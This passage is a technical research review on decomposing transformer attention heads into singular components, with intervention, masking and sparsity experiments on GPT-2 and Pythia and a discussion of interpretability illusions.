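The component in the first row writes about 17 units towards feminine words whether the prompt is about a man or a woman. It can't help the model choose between "he" and "she", so the mask can replace its value with the one from the other prompt with almost no effect on the model's predictions. Deleting the component would instead remove a large constant push towards feminine words, and the model might then predict "he" too often. The mask value therefore doesn't show that the model can do without the component.

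This explanation is incomplete, because the mask keeps the components in the last two rows even though their contributions change about as little as the first component's. The layer 6 component could matter through later layers, since more of them can use its output. Both components also rank below the top 20, so a cutoff there would have discarded them despite their readable lists.

The mask keeps some QK components that rank even lower. In head 1 of layer 9, on the greater-than task, component 59 of 64 has a mask value of 1. In 82% of prompts, it attends most to the year digits needed for the comparison. In head 6 of layer 9, on the indirect-object task, component 28 has a mask value of 0.97, compared with 0.53 for component 1. Component 28 responds strongly to people's names, while component 1 mainly detects the first token of the text.

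A component with a recognizable function can still have a low mask value if other components do the same job. Component 26 of head 1 in layer 9 picks out the same year digits in 91% of prompts, more often than component 59, but its mask value is close to zero. Several components of that head pick out these digits, and the penalty on mask values favors dropping any that the task doesn't require.

The researchers say their selected components reproduce the model's predictions much better than components with the largest singular values or random directions used in the same way, but the main text gives no figures for this comparison. They also caution that the mask doesn't fully establish what each component causes, and that they tested only one small model.

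### Swapping the pronoun components

For a more direct test, the researchers changed what the gender-related OV components write. They recorded each component's average projection on "he" prompts and on "she" prompts. On a new "he" prompt, they replaced the actual projection a with the "she" average a′ by adding

(a′ − a) σᵢ vᵢ

to the final residual stream, and did the reverse on "she" prompts. They also repeated the test with this change multiplied by up to 20.

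| Size of the change | "he" predictions that became "she" | "she" predictions that became "he" |
|---|---|---|
| Normal | 83.5% | 4.7% |
| Doubled | 100% | 67.0% |
| Multiplied by 5 | 100% | 100% |

At normal strength, the swap moved the average score difference for "he" prompts from 2.53 points in favor of "he" to 1.10 points in favor of "she". For "she" prompts, the lead for "she" fell from 2.84 to 1.01 points but did not reverse. The components clearly affect the choice of pronoun, but the complete control that *Beyond Components* reports depends on amplifying the change. With the change multiplied by 20, the wrong pronoun led by more than 40 points, compared with differences of 2 or 3 points in the unmodified model.

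Swapping only the masculine components on "he" prompts changed 8.9% of predictions at normal strength, and swapping only the feminine ones on "she" prompts changed 2.8%, so the effect is spread over several components. The reported results don't include a comparison swap of unrelated components, which would show how easily any change of this size flips a pronoun.

Adding the change at the end of the model also bypasses the later layers, so they can't compensate for it or use the component's output. The test therefore measures only the component's direct effect on the scores.

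### Components as signals between heads

Earlier work looked for components that one head writes and another reads. *Talking Heads* (2024), by Merullo, Eickhoff and Pavlick, studied the heads that GPT-2 uses for indirect object identification. Duplicate-token heads detect that a name occurs twice. Inhibition heads use this information to steer the mover heads away from the repeated name, and the mover heads then copy the other name.

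The paper measures how strongly two heads are connected with a composition score, which compares the size of the product of their weight matrices with the sizes of the two matrices. Scores for whole heads are noisy, because a connection may involve only a small part of each matrix. Scoring one component of the earlier head at a time made the connections much clearer. For a component with write direction v and a later matrix W, the score becomes

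‖vᵀW‖ / ‖W‖,

where the bars denote the square root of the sum of squared entries. The singular value cancels, so a weak component can score as high as a strong one.

A single component dominated the connection for each inhibition head. One duplicate-token head connected to the inhibition heads far more strongly through two components than through any others. High scores show only that the weights allow communication, so the researchers also scaled components in the running model. Scaling one inhibition component changed where a mover head attended, but scaling other components or using random heads did not.

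In *Sparse Attention Decomposition Applied to Circuit Tracing* (2024), Franco and Crovella found that a few QK components usually account for most of an attention score. They treated the part of the residual stream along those components' read directions as a signal from earlier heads. Changing these signals affected the attention heads that read them and GPT-2's performance on the indirect-object task.

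Franco and Crovella extended this method in 2025. According to the summary of that work in Franco and colleagues' 2026 paper, some singular vectors are nearly identical across several heads. This redundancy can also hide a component's use, because removing the component from one head leaves nearly the same direction available to the others.

### Taking an attention score apart

The 2026 paper tests more systematically whether attention depends on a few components. For a token vector r that attends and a token vector s that receives attention, the score is a sum over the QK components:

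r·W_QK·s = Σₖ (r·uₖ) σₖ (vₖ·s).

Attention weights depend only on the differences between tokens' scores, so adding the same number to every score doesn't change them. Franco and colleagues therefore decompose the relative attention, which is a token's score minus the average score of the other tokens.

The subtraction can cancel a strong component's contribution. Suppose component 1 has a singular value of 10 and adds 30 points to every token's score. It then adds nothing to any token's relative attention. If component 60 has a singular value of 0.5 and adds 4 points to one token's score and none to the others, it adds 4 points to that token's relative attention.

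They used two measures. The first is the smallest number of terms whose sum reaches the relative attention. The second is a sparsity score, which is the square of the terms' average size, divided by the average of their squares. The score is 1 if all the terms are equally large and 1/64 if only one of 64 terms is nonzero.

The count alone can mislead because it ignores negative terms. If the terms are 5, 4, 3, −4 and −4, the total is 4, and the first term is enough to reach it, so the count is 1. But the sparsity score is 0.98, which correctly reflects the fact that all five terms are large.

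### What the attention tests found

The first model was Pythia-160M, which has 130 available training checkpoints. The researchers gave each checkpoint the same prompt, which ends with "Simon decided to give a basketball to" and has "Andrew" as the correct next word. They looked at 12 heads and pairs of tokens that earlier work had identified as part of the model's method for this task. The heads included four name movers, three inhibition heads and three induction heads.

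By the end of training, 1 to 4 components were typically enough to rebuild a head's relative attention. That number fell during training, and so did the sparsity score, with a curve similar to the toy model's. In the toy model, attention scores were sparse only when the tokens contained features that the head had learned to detect. Some Pythia heads became much less sparse than others, perhaps because they respond to more features at once.

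The second test used GPT-2 small and 128 indirect-object prompts with different names, objects and sentence patterns. The counts varied across heads but were small in most cases, so the Pythia result probably does not depend on its single prompt. The two models also represent token positions differently, so the effective QK matrix changes with the distance between two tokens in Pythia but not in GPT-2.

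In Pythia, the components that contributed most to a head's attention score often had some of the smallest singular values. This suggests that the scores were not sparse simply because the head's matrix had a few very strong components. For QK matrices, this is the clearest evidence that discarding lower-ranked components can remove much of what determines a head's attention.

In a control, the researchers randomly rotated the two sets of singular vectors in each Pythia head, kept the singular values unchanged, and recalculated the sparsity score at each checkpoint. The score no longer declined during training. The singular values alone therefore can't explain the sparse scores, which depend on how the singular vectors match the tokens.

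The control matters because random terms could also produce a count of 1 to 4. If the 64 terms were independent random numbers from a bell curve centered on zero, and their total were positive and of typical size, the three largest would usually be enough to reach that total. Heads that attend strongly to a token have larger totals and would need more terms. But the researchers report the rotation control only for the sparsity score, so that score is better evidence than the count.

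Rotating the singular vectors while keeping the singular values fixed also produces a different matrix. The control shows that Pythia's heads differ from random heads with the same spectrum. It doesn't compare the singular components with other ways of splitting up the same head, and another set of directions might give sparser scores.

Like the toy model, these tests concern QK matrices and provide little evidence about the OV components behind the word lists. The 12 Pythia heads were also already known to matter for this one task. Splitting a score into terms shows which components produced the attention, but it doesn't change anything in the model, so finding out whether the prediction depends on that attention requires a separate test.

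### Effects that only the intervention produces

Changing a component can affect the prediction even if the model doesn't normally use that component to make the prediction. Makelov, Lange and Nanda raised this objection in 2023 against experiments that replace the part of an internal vector along one direction with its value from another prompt.

Singular components can have the same problem. Suppose a head writes in a plane spanned by two directions, d and p. Nothing later in the model responds to d, but a later layer responds strongly to p. The head writes (1, 0) on "he" prompts and (−1, 0) on "she" prompts, so it never writes along p and has no effect on the pronoun.

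Suppose the head's two components write along (1, 1)/√2 and (1, −1)/√2. Both change with the prompt, but their effects on p cancel. If a researcher runs a "he" prompt but gives only the first component its value from a "she" prompt, the head writes (0, −1). The later layer responds, so the component appears to control the pronoun. This effect is real in the altered model, but the original model never uses this path to choose the pronoun.

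Swapping the whole head's output is a useful check. In this example, it changes (1, 0) to (−1, 0) and does not affect the prediction, so the single-component result is misleading. The check matters most for amplified swaps, because they push the residual stream further from anything the model normally produces.

In a 2024 reply to Makelov, Lange and Nanda, Zhengxuan Wu and colleagues argued that the definition of an illusion was too broad and also ruled out explanations that most researchers would accept. They attributed the illusions found in practice to how the experiments trained and evaluated the directions. Part of the dispute concerns directions that an optimizer finds by searching for the largest effect. The weights fix singular components in advance, which leaves less room for such a search, but a learned mask can still select components whose effects depend on an unusual combination.

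### Beyond one task

Most of this evidence comes from short prompts about names, pronouns and years. The component for Halloween and pumpkin spice that Cho and colleagues found in Llama 3.2-1B would probably look inactive on all of these prompts. A component that has no effect on these tasks may still be essential on other text. *Beyond Components* acknowledges that the components it finds depend heavily on the dataset.

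Testing a component on a large sample of ordinary text can hide rare effects, because they almost vanish in the average. Suppose deleting a component raises the model's loss by 2 on one token in 10,000 and changes nothing elsewhere. The average loss then rises by only 0.0002, which is easy to dismiss as noise. The same deletion has a large effect when the researcher measures the loss only on the texts that activate the component most. Deleting other components of the same head on the same texts, and comparing the results, shows whether the effect is specific to that component.
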